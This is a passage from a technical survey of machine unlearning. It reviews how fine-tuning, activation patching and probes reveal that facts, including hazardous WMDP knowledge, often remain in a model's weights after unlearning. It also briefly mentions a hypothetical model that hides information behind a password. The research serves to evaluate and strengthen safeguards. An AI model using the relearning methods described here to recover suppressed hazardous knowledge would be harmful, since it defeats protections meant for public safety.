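The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four datasets: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from MMLU (with different subjects in $T$ and $V$), a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the birth years of invented people. The model had learned the first three kinds of fact in pretraining, and the researchers taught it the birth years by fine-tuning. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, at a strength that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained questions.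 Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}.$$

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Fine-tuning still recovered the event years even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, concludes that current methods are much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

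The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, which affects both high and low rates. The questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. If the original model scores 68%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 60%, which is about 81% of the way from guessing back to the original score. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the information is still there.

For the invented birth years, the recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original model knew nearly all of them, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods left very little that fine-tuning could recover. RMU's recovery rate was high even for these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts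 more superficially than pretraining does, and they warn that experiments on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

### When the fine-tuning itself teaches

The test goes wrong if learning the facts in $T$ helps with those in $V$. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found this with the fictitious authors from *TOFU*. They compiled ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the dataset, on 100 to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it can't have known anything about them. Presumably the correct options share some pattern that the wrong ones lack. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovery of unlearned information.

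Feng and colleagues also found that recovery tends to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning text has the same format as the text used for unlearning. A failure to recover a fact may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong format. To check whether fine-tuning taught the fact rather than recovered it, experimenters can fine-tune a model that was never trained on the fact in the same way, but such a model rarely exists for facts learned in pretraining.

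### Forgetting the phrasing and keeping the name

A model can recover unlearned facts after fine-tuning on data that contain none of them. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, attributed this to a shared topic, so that text about Harry Potter would bring back unlearned answers about Harry Potter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and found the comparison unfair, because the fine-tuning sets differed in size and some models had therefore received more updates than others. When every model received the same number of updates and was judged by its best score during fine-tuning, most of the advantage of text on the same topic disappeared. Lorem ipsum placeholder text brought back about as much of the Harry Potter material as text about Harry Potter did.

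They then compared topic and sentence form directly. A Llama-2 model learned all the *TOFU* authors, then unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same way as the test questions, but about authors the model was meant to remember. In one set of runs, the second set brought back 80% of the forgotten names after 23 updates, while the first had brought back none after 47.

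The wording of the answers may explain this. A typical one begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", gives the country and date of birth, and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Everything before the name is a template that recurs in many answers. Unlearning lowers the probability of every word in an answer, so the template is affected by every example that uses it, while a given name is affected by only one. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the loss rose more for the template than for the names as unlearning went on.

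To check that this was the cause, they wrote the template into the start of the model's answer, up to the word "is", and let the model continue. It produced the "forgotten" name in about 90% of cases, so the unlearning had mainly affected the phrasing. The figure is rough because the test covered only ten authors, but nobody could guess such names. The check also changes no weights, so it can't teach the model the names, as fine-tuning can.

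Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning largely fixed this. With the template supplied, the model still gave 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps, but none at later checkpoints. After 50 steps, fine-tuning on questions of the same form no longer brought the names back. Rewording also did less damage to what the model was supposed to keep. Its answers about retained authors had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning.

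This matters for FUR, which measures efficacy by how much a reasoning step's probability falls, because most of that fall could come from the sentence's frame. Restricting the loss to content words reduces the risk, but words such as "computer" and "needs" can also be part of a frame. To test how much of the content is gone, one could give the altered model the first half of the sentence and see whether it still supplies the rest.

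### Recovery compared with a model that never learned

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, build the never-taught reference into the score. They work with image generators and make each one forget a class of images. They then fine-tune it for 50 updates on 20 images of that class and calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{|p^{(50)} - p^{(0)}|}{|p_{\mathrm{r}}^{(50)} - p_{\mathrm{r}}^{(0)}|}.$$

Here $p^{(t)}$ is the share of generated images that belong to the forgotten class after $t$ updates, and $p_{\mathrm{r}}^{(t)}$ is the same share for a model trained only on the retain set. A value of 1 means that the class comes back exactly as fast as it would if it were new, and a value above 1 means that it comes back faster.

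The score was between 0 and 0.32 for generators of handwritten digits (MNIST) that had unlearned the digit 1, and between 1.33 and 1.53 for generators of celebrity portraits (CelebA) that had unlearned male faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit was forgotten but the male faces were still encoded in the weights.

The conclusion about the faces is reasonable, but the one about the digit is doubtful. A model that had lost only the digit should score about 1. A model that learns the digit at less than a third of the normal rate has become somewhat resistant to learning it, which could happen whether or not it still retains information about the digit. The score of 0 came from gradient ascent, which had completely ruined the generator's images. Each score also comes from a single run and 128 generated images.

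*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same problem in language models. Some seemed to resist relearning only because their general behavior had collapsed, so a low recovery score is hard to interpret without a measure of the model's other abilities.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) include both the reference and the measure of general ability. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on *TOFU* data and scored how much of the forgotten answers could be extracted. The last column gives a utility score for what the model should have kept, where higher is better.

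| | Forgotten content after unlearning | After fine-tuning on retained items | After fine-tuning on retained and forgotten items | Utility after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught reference | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Pruning, strong | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
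| Pruning, milder | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The reference hardly changes, so this fine-tuning teaches the model almost nothing about the forgotten authors, and nearly all the recovery in the other rows comes from information that was still in the weights. The clearest case is RMU, whose score was not far from the reference right after unlearning but about ten times as high after the strongest test. The results for gradient difference also show that fine-tuned facts aren't always easy to remove, despite the result for the invented birth years.

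### Methods that resist relearning

The last two rows of the table come from Forget-Retain Pruning, Chen and colleagues' proposed method. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If an input is inactive on retained text, fine-tuning on that text can't change the weights attached to it. The method finds weights whose inputs are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and sets them to zero. This pruning protects less well against fine-tuning on forgotten items than on retained text, because the forgotten items activate those inputs again.

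The strong version almost matches the reference after fine-tuning, but it reduces the model's utility by more than a third. The milder version leaves utility about the same as NPO and gradient difference do, and less of the forgotten content returns than with those methods. The milder version may be the better choice for a probe, even though more content returns than with the strong one, because the strong version makes it much harder for an experimenter to show that a changed answer isn't due to damage.

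Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the fragility of other methods by the directions in which they move a model's activations. A few directions account for most of the variation in activations on the forget set. Ordinary unlearning acts mainly along these, and fine-tuning easily reverses the change. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that fine-tuning undoes in $t$ steps is about

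$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time fine-tuning has undone 90% of the change in one direction, it has undone only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the change has to happen in the remaining directions. They combine it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from the gradient. They also try both with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of the MLP layers as different from the originals as possible. The table gives results in percent for the event-year questions from Deeb and Roger's test. The original Llama-3.1-8B model scored 68.4 on these questions and 65.1 on MMLU.

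| | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on $T$ | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

With the best combination, accuracy after fine-tuning is only about 6 points above guessing, and the MMLU score drops by 1.3 points. On these questions, most of the improvement comes from CIR and a smaller part from MCU. The table also helps address the worry that fine-tuning teaches the model the answers. If the model could infer the facts in $V$ from those in $T$, accuracy should have risen a lot in every row. It rose by only 2 to 5 points in the two rows with MCU, so the 31-point rise with plain RMU must come almost entirely from information still in the weights,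 unless the more resistant models had become worse at learning in general.

An unlearning method can suppress answers strongly and still be reversed by fine-tuning. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a method that lowers the probability of *TOFU*'s forgotten answers to between 0.002 and 0.015, whereas a model never taught them gives 0.12 to 0.17. On a combined score for forgetting and retained ability, the method gets about 0.80 and the never-taught model gets 0.66 to 0.68. But they acknowledge that fine-tuning on the forget set can undo the method's effects. The combined score rewards a model for making answers less likely than they would be for a model that never learned them, so an experimenter who chose a method by that score could easily end up with a reversible one.

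Resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the information was removed, either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the others. A commenter on Roger's essay describes a more extreme case, in which a model gives the information only after a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, the test would miss the information even though it was still there. The more a method is optimized to resist relearning, the weaker the evidence from a failed relearning attempt that the information is gone.

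### When a reversible block is good enough

Neuroscientists often prefer a block they can reverse. They cool a small region of an animal's brain, or inject a drug that silences it, and test the animal before, during and after. The animal's recovery makes the result more convincing, because permanent damage can't explain a deficit that goes away.

An unlearning probe meant to measure what the present model does without access to a fact can still work if fine-tuning brings the fact back. A comment on Roger's essay imagines a magic scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model but leaves a hole of exactly that shape, which a little fine-tuning fills in again. A reply objects that an attacker might exploit the hole, which is a good objection if the aim is security. For a probe, the hole does no harm as long as the model can't use it to recover the fact while answering. The hole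 would matter in a study of what training data contributed, because a model retrained without the data wouldn't have one.

The block has to close every route by which the behavior uses the fact. An experiment by Deeb and Roger shows how a method can fail to do this. They froze the second half of a model's layers and trained the first half on invented birth years until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birth years but stayed at 82% on other people's. The layers that had learned the birth years hadn't changed, though, and fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birth years quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

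If an experimenter asked this model whether one of the forgotten people was old enough to vote in 1980, the early layers could still pass on the birth year, and the later layers might use it for the comparison even though the model no longer outputs it. A correct answer would then not show whether the model needs the birth year. For a probe like this, where in the network the suppression happens therefore matters more than whether someone can reverse it.

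A simple calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Let $r$ be the share of answers that rely on the unlearned facts, and $a$ the share of those facts that the behavior can still reach. Leaving aside guesses and damage, the share of answers that change is

$$c = r\,(1-a).$$

If every answer relies on its fact but the model can still use 90% of the facts after unlearning, only 10% of the answers change. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model hardly needs the facts. The *TOFU* models that gave 90% of the names once they had the template could produce this result, even though the unlearning would seem to have worked if the experimenter tested it with direct questions.

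The recovery rate can't reliably be used to estimate $a$ and correct for it, because fine-tuning may open routes that were closed when the model answered. A high recovery rate therefore leaves $a$ unknown. If a model can still learn normally but its recovery rate is no higher than that of a never-taught model, this is evidence that $a$ is close to zero, and an unchanged answer then becomes informative. Testing models whose knowledge is known in advance is the best way to judge how well relearning scores track what a model holds.

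Even if unlearning only blocks information temporarily, a changed answer can show that the model relied on that information, as long as the block's effect is specific. A relearning test therefore wouldn't undermine the evidence from changed answers in FUR. The controls of Mitsuhashi and colleagues showed that the weakness of this evidence is specificity.

Reversibility could also help to show that an effect is specific. After Deeb and Roger's kind of fine-tuning, some facts in $V$ return and others don't. An experimenter could ask the dependent questions again and check whether the original answers return for the same facts. If the answers return just as often for facts that are still missing, the fine-tuning has probably repaired general damage. If they return mainly for the facts that returned, that is much stronger evidence that the model relies on those facts to answer the questions than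 the first change alone.

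## What inspection of weights and activations shows after unlearning

A relearning test changes the model, so it can't show where in the network unlearning acted or which routes to a fact were open before the test. Researchers who have the weights can investigate both directly by comparing each part of the unlearned model with the same part of the original.

### Swapping activations and restoring weights

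Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this early on with Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They relied on a common picture of the MLP as a memory. In layer $\ell$, it turns incoming activations $x^\ell$ into the output

$$M^\ell = \sum_i m_i^\ell\, v_i^\ell, \qquad m^\ell = f(W_K^\ell x^\ell).$$

The value vectors $v_i^\ell$ are the rows of the MLP's second matrix, and in this picture they hold the facts. The coefficients $m_i^\ell$ depend on the text and set how much each value vector contributes. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between words, carries the result to where the model uses it.

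Unlearning could have changed any of these, so the researchers undid the changes separately. To restore weights, they copied the original value vectors back into the unlearned model. To swap activations (usually called activation patching), they ran the original model on a question, recorded its coefficients or attention outputs, and wrote those numbers into the unlearned model while it processed the same question. They repaired five neighboring layers at a time and compared the models' scores for each possible next word:

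$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distance from repaired to original model}}{\text{squared distance from unlearned to original model}}.$$

A knowledge recovery score (KRS) of 0 means the repair did nothing, and 1 means it brought back the original output. Restoring the value vectors gave a KRS below 0.001 in every layer. Swapping in both the coefficients and the attention outputs gave a highest KRS above 0.9.

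Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. The low score after restoring the value vectors is weak evidence for this, because those vectors can't help unless the coefficients activate them. The high score is better evidence, since the model reached it with the value vectors left after unlearning. But the swapped-in activations came from a run in which the original model had already retrieved the answer, so they may have supplied part of it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports the conclusion from the weights alone. Existing methods barely changed the vectors that encode a concept, while directly disabling those vectors removed the knowledge.

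These results concern fine-tuning that can also adjust the coefficients and attention. FUR, the test of single reasoning steps, updates only the matrices that contain the value vectors, so it must change some of those vectors. It could still leave the relevant vectors unchanged and change others to cancel their effect.

### Neurons that learn to block an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such cancellation. Unlearning can make an answer less likely by weakening the neurons that push it up or by strengthening others that push it down. They estimated the contribution of neuron $i$ to answer $y$ as

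$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. They then unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama-3.2-3B. For most methods, the negative contributions grew by more than the positive ones shrank. The researchers call neurons that learn to push the answer down spurious unlearning neurons. With gradient difference, these appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which words the model connects.

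The formula may exaggerate this growth. For a choice between two answers, the gradient of $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.05 when $P$ is 0.95 and 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5. Positive and negative contributions can therefore both grow fivefold just because the model has become less certain. Gradient difference also increased the positive contributions, which fits this explanation.

Their result with the logit lens doesn't have this problem. At each layer, they checked whether the model ranked the correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A model without the fact should do so half the time, but after gradient difference the rate was about 20% in layers 18 to 27. Always picking the lower-ranked answer would have been right about 80% of the time, so the activations still contained the information.

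The researchers' own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference that keeps negative contributions from growing. With SSIUU, the logit lens gave roughly 50%. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten celebrity facts, the model correctly answered 15% of the other questions that it had got wrong after unlearning, compared with 48% for plain gradient difference. Each question had three options, so a model that knew nothing and simply changed its guesses could score about 33%. The 48% therefore suggests that knowledge remained after gradient difference, but the 15% doesn't prove that SSIUU removed it. On *TOFU*, the same kind of fine-tuning raised the overlap with the forgotten answers from 18% to 32%, so SSIUU had probably left some information there.

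### Late layers change most

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated *TOFU* into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on facts about its invented authors in one language, then trained the models to unlearn two of those authors in the same language or another. Their main method was direct preference optimization, which here trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

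In Qwen, the activations for a question pointed in nearly the same direction before and after unlearning in the early and middle layers. They diverged mainly in the late layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language. The researchers caution that similar activations don't prove that the model retrieves or uses the same facts. In another of their analyses, the activations for Chinese questions before and after unlearning could be told apart by layer 10, so the earlier layers had changed somewhat too.

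A further experiment makes suppression a more likely explanation. The researchers unlearned a different set of authors, averaged the resulting change in activations, and subtracted this average from the first unlearned model's activations as it answered questions. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random changes of the same size recovered much less. The procedure doesn't alter weights or use the forgotten answers, but the percentages are upper limits because the researchers chose the strength of the subtraction using the forgotten questions.

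Forgetting also spread unevenly between languages. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors in Turkish got 99% of the questions right in Turkish and 11% in English. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. But when the model had learned about the authors in English instead, unlearning in Turkish cut its English score by only 16 points. Testing unlearning in one language can therefore miss much of what the model can still express in another.

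### Networks whose stored knowledge is readable

Large models give only indirect signs of what their weights hold. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that are small enough to read. Each network learned a logical formula such as

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee \dots$$

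Each network had to output "yes" when every variable in at least one clause was true. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the variables of a clause, so they detect it. Other neurons suppress false positives caused by true variables that don't complete a clause. The researchers treated each clause as a concept and made the networks forget one or two. Combinatorial interpretability is the study of these weight patterns, which show directly whether a network still encodes a clause.

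The researchers compared three methods: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task vector method trains the network further on the target clause, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction from the change this training produced. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. The researchers chose settings at which the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

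The table gives results for clauses that share no variables. The change in the clause's weights is a cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. The other columns give the median number of fine-tuning rounds, up to a limit of 60, before the network again detected the forgotten clause in 80% of cases.

| | Change in clause weights | Fine-tuning on the forgotten clause | Fine-tuning on all clauses | Fine-tuning on other clauses |
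|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vectors | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors only inhibited the forgotten clause. The pattern that detects it remained in the weights almost unchanged, and training on other clauses often made it work again. This happened faster and more often when the clauses shared variables. In that case, a clause forgotten through task vectors always came back, typically within 6 rounds.

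Distillation removed the concept by producing a network that had never been trained on it. Training on other clauses never revived the forgotten one when the clauses shared no variables, and revived it in only 6% of cases when they shared some. The distance of about 1 is weaker evidence, because a network that starts from random weights would probably encode even the retained clauses differently. The distilled network also failed to learn the clause from data that included it, but that may only mean that its new encoding left little room for another clause.

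Kodama and colleagues also ask how training on other clauses can revive a forgotten one. Small random changes might be enough to undo a shallow edit, or training might systematically reverse it. They measured what fraction of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the same line as the weights' movement during unlearning. For task vectors, the fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 on average, and for gradient ascent it was mostly lower but at least 0.71. They take this as evidence of systematic reversal.

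This rules out random drift, but the high fractions may have a simpler cause. The variables in a clause have interchangeable roles, so almost any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together. Unlearning and recovery would then run along the same line even if nothing specific to the forgotten clause guided the recovery. Comparing the fractions with those for a clause the network had never learned would show how much of the effect this explains.

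### Whether better targeting helps

If ordinary unlearning leaves the stored fact intact, unlearning could instead target the place where the model stores it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays. In Gemma-7B, the MLPs in layers 2 to 7 add the sport to the activations at the athlete's name, and later parts of the model extract it for the answer. Guo and colleagues restricted unlearning to those early MLPs and compared this with automatic methods that pick the components with the greatest effect on the output, which tend to be the later ones.

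The table gives accuracy in percent after unlearning the sport of all basketball players. The multiple-choice questions have four options and a different format from the unlearning text.

| Weights updated | Forgotten facts, original format | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
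| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Targeting the lookup clearly beats targeting the output. Its advantage over updating all MLPs is less clear here, since 27.9% is close to guessing and 11% is well below it. But on a more varied set of facts in Gemma-2-9B, the lookup method scored 29.5%, closer to guessing than the 39.0% from updating all MLPs. In the sports tests, it was also the most resistant to fine-tuning on two of the forgotten athletes.

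Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a controlled experiment. They trained models on the fictitious *TOFU* authors to be retained, then taught the models the authors to be forgotten by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. This let them compare unlearning in that 10% with unlearning in a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, using the correct region did not significantly improve the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and every p-value was above 0.3. Existing methods for finding the region did slightly worse than choosing it at random.

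The wrong region worked about as well even when the researchers trained each MLP's output to match the never-taught model's. The value vectors that had learned the forgotten authors stayed unchanged, and changes elsewhere compensated for them. This would not count as removal from the weights, but it may be good enough for an unlearning probe because, at least on the text tested, later layers receive nearly the same input as they would in a model that never learned the facts.

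The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues' regions were scattered over all the layers, so either region could interfere with a fact at any stage, whereas Guo and colleagues compared early stages with late ones. The stage could easily matter even if the exact weights within it don't. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether fine-tuning brought the facts back, the test on which precise targeting should help most.

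Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LACUNA*. They taught OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, and confined the details for each group of people to a separate 5% of the trainable weights. They then measured how well an unlearning method's changes distinguished the right weights from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO (a variant of NPO), scored 0.515. Gradient difference restricted to the right weights scored 0.915, largely because of that restriction.

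After fine-tuning on other people's details, the restricted version leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking numerical details such as phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes forgetting more robust, but their comparison changes the unlearning method as well as the location. A fairer test would combine the two designs by applying the same method to the right region and to a random one, then fine-tuning both models. They acknowledge that for facts from ordinary pretraining, there may be no clearly defined region to target.

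### What a probe can read and what a model uses

Experiments on image classifiers show why information that can be read from a model after unlearning may not be left over from training. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget a class of images, then trained a linear probe on the last layer of activations, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. After unlearning, the classifiers got at most 0.2% of the forgotten class's images right. The table gives the probe's accuracy on that class, in percent.

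| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 75 |
| Never-taught reference | 77 | 85 |
| Training on random labels | 92 | 79 |
| SCRUB (disagreeing with the original model) | 75 | 72 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain term) | 67 | 67 |

A probe can find airplanes in a model that never learned the class, because features such as wings and sky also help with birds and ships. Only the random-label result on CIFAR-10 is well above the reference, so most of these figures are not evidence of leftover knowledge. Gao and colleagues make a stronger argument using the final classifier, which turns activations into class labels. Updating only this classifier produced about the same apparent forgetting as updating the whole network, even though all the earlier layers stayed the same.

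They also propose a method that keeps the classifier aligned with the activations. In one version, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31%. They count a score below the reference as a success, but when unlearning is used for measurement, such a score means that it removed too much.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use probes to estimate how much information unlearning leaves behind. Let $Y$ indicate whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be its activations in the original and unlearned models. They split the information about $Y$ in the original model into two parts,

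$$I(Y;B) = I_{\mathrm{unique}} + I_{\mathrm{shared}}.$$

The unique part is present only in $B$ and counts as unlearned knowledge. The shared part is also present in $U$ and counts as residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they train a linear probe on each model's final layer and require the two probes to make the same predictions. These are their results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on *TOFU*, with the sum added.

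| | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Retraining left only 0.002 bits, so the audit has a sensible zero point. The sum should be the same in every row because the original model is the same, but it varies by 0.26 bits, so differences between methods smaller than that may just be estimation error. The label is also a limitation, since a model can distinguish questions about forgotten authors without being able to answer them.

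Measurements at the final layer can be misleading. RMU has the least measured residual knowledge in this audit, but in Chen and colleagues' relearning test on *TOFU*, models unlearned with RMU recovered more of the forgotten content than those unlearned with any other method. RMU scrambles the activations on forget-set text, so a probe detects little in the last layer even if the weights still hold the facts. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a low value doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed, although a high value can reveal incomplete unlearning.

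A linear probe can miss information even in the layer it examines. Suppose a model encodes whether a landmark is in Paris by whether two activations have the same sign. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, a linear probe trained in the usual way performs at chance, although the next layer could easily compute the answer. More flexible probes would catch this, but they can also learn the task from their own training examples, so it is even more important to compare their results with those from a model that was never taught the information. Researchers can also test probes on models that they already know have or lack the information.

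An experimenter must change the information a probe reads to find out whether the model uses it. In the Eiffel Tower example, they could replace the part of the activations that encodes Paris with the part that encodes London for Big Ben. If the answer to the EU question switches from "yes" to "no", the model uses the city at that layer. If the model still gives the right answers for swapped-in cities after unlearning, its knowledge of countries and the EU is probably intact, and a changed answer about the tower is more likely to come from losing the city.

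## Damage to other knowledge and how it can imitate dependence

In the Eiffel Tower example, unlearning the city can change the EU answer just by weakening what the model knows about France or the EU. This is a false positive, because the answer seems to have relied on the target when it relied on other knowledge that unlearning damaged by accident.

The earlier formula for the share of changed answers, $c = r(1-a)$, left out damage. Let $d$ be the probability that damage alone changes an answer. If damage strikes equally often whether or not an answer relies on the target, then

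$$c = r(1-a) + \big[1 - r(1-a)\big]\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(1-a) = \frac{c-d}{1-d}.$$

Suppose 30% of the answers change. If $d$ is 2%, about 29% of all answers changed through reliance on the target. If $d$ is 25%, only about 7% did. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on $d$, which an experimenter can estimate only from questions that unlearning harms about as much as it harms the ones under test.

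### Why a general benchmark can miss the damage

The usual check for damage to other knowledge is average accuracy on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU was used to make Llama-3.1-8B forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The model's accuracy on three nearby MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security) fell by 28% of its original value. If the other 54 subjects had stayed the same, the MMLU average would have fallen by only about 1.5% of its value. For a model that scores 65%, that is a loss of about one point, which most researchers would accept as harmless.

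Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for losses that standard benchmarks miss. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If a forgotten text explained how to mix a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They also trained another model to find questions, on any topic, that the unlearned model answered badly. The unlearned model's answers got the lowest possible quality score on as many as 75.2% of the keyword questions and 98.7% of the questions found by the search, although the original model could answer them.

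The 98.7% is a poor measure of how much the models had lost overall, because the search kept only questions that produced terrible answers. The keyword questions are a fairer sample, since their wording didn't depend on the unlearned model. When the researchers added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new failures appeared elsewhere. A retain set may therefore protect little beyond its own contents, and good results on similar questions don't show that other knowledge is intact.

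### Damage is greatest near the target

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how damage spreads by making two models forget 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, using three methods. For every model and method, perplexity rose most on the forgotten passages, less on other passages about the same topic and least on other topics. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, for which they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

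| | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The damage outside the target is large compared with the forgetting. This version of gradient ascent had no retain-set term, so it is close to a worst case. But a fall in accuracy understates how many answers changed, because some wrong answers become right and offset part of the loss. An unlearning probe counts changes in both directions.

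*Confess What You Know* (2026) found that damage also grew with the share of forget-set items that the model had never known. Unlearning these items can't remove any knowledge, but it still changes the weights, so an experimenter should first check that the model knows the target.

Distance between activations also predicts damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that a language model's answers changed most for retained examples whose activations were closest to those of the forget set. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, tested the same idea with image classifiers that forgot one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives percent accuracy on test images from the other nine classes and on the 2% of those images that most resembled the forgotten class.

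| | All retained images | Closest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 57.8 |
| Never-taught reference | 94.7 | 81.1 |
| DELETE (imitates the original's other predictions) | 94.0 | 74.4 |
| SalUn (changes selected weights) | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| Learn to Unlearn (trains misclassification) | 89.4 | 53.9 |
| NegGrad (gradient ascent) | 81.4 | 37.8 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy hides local damage. The table supports this mainly because it includes the never-taught reference. Retraining without the class improves accuracy on the closest images by 23 points, presumably because the model can no longer mistake them for the forgotten class. SalUn's 63.9% is slightly above the original model but 17 points below the reference. Forgetting a class raises accuracy on similar images while damage lowers it, and a comparison with the original model shows only the net effect.

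### Recoverable or destructive

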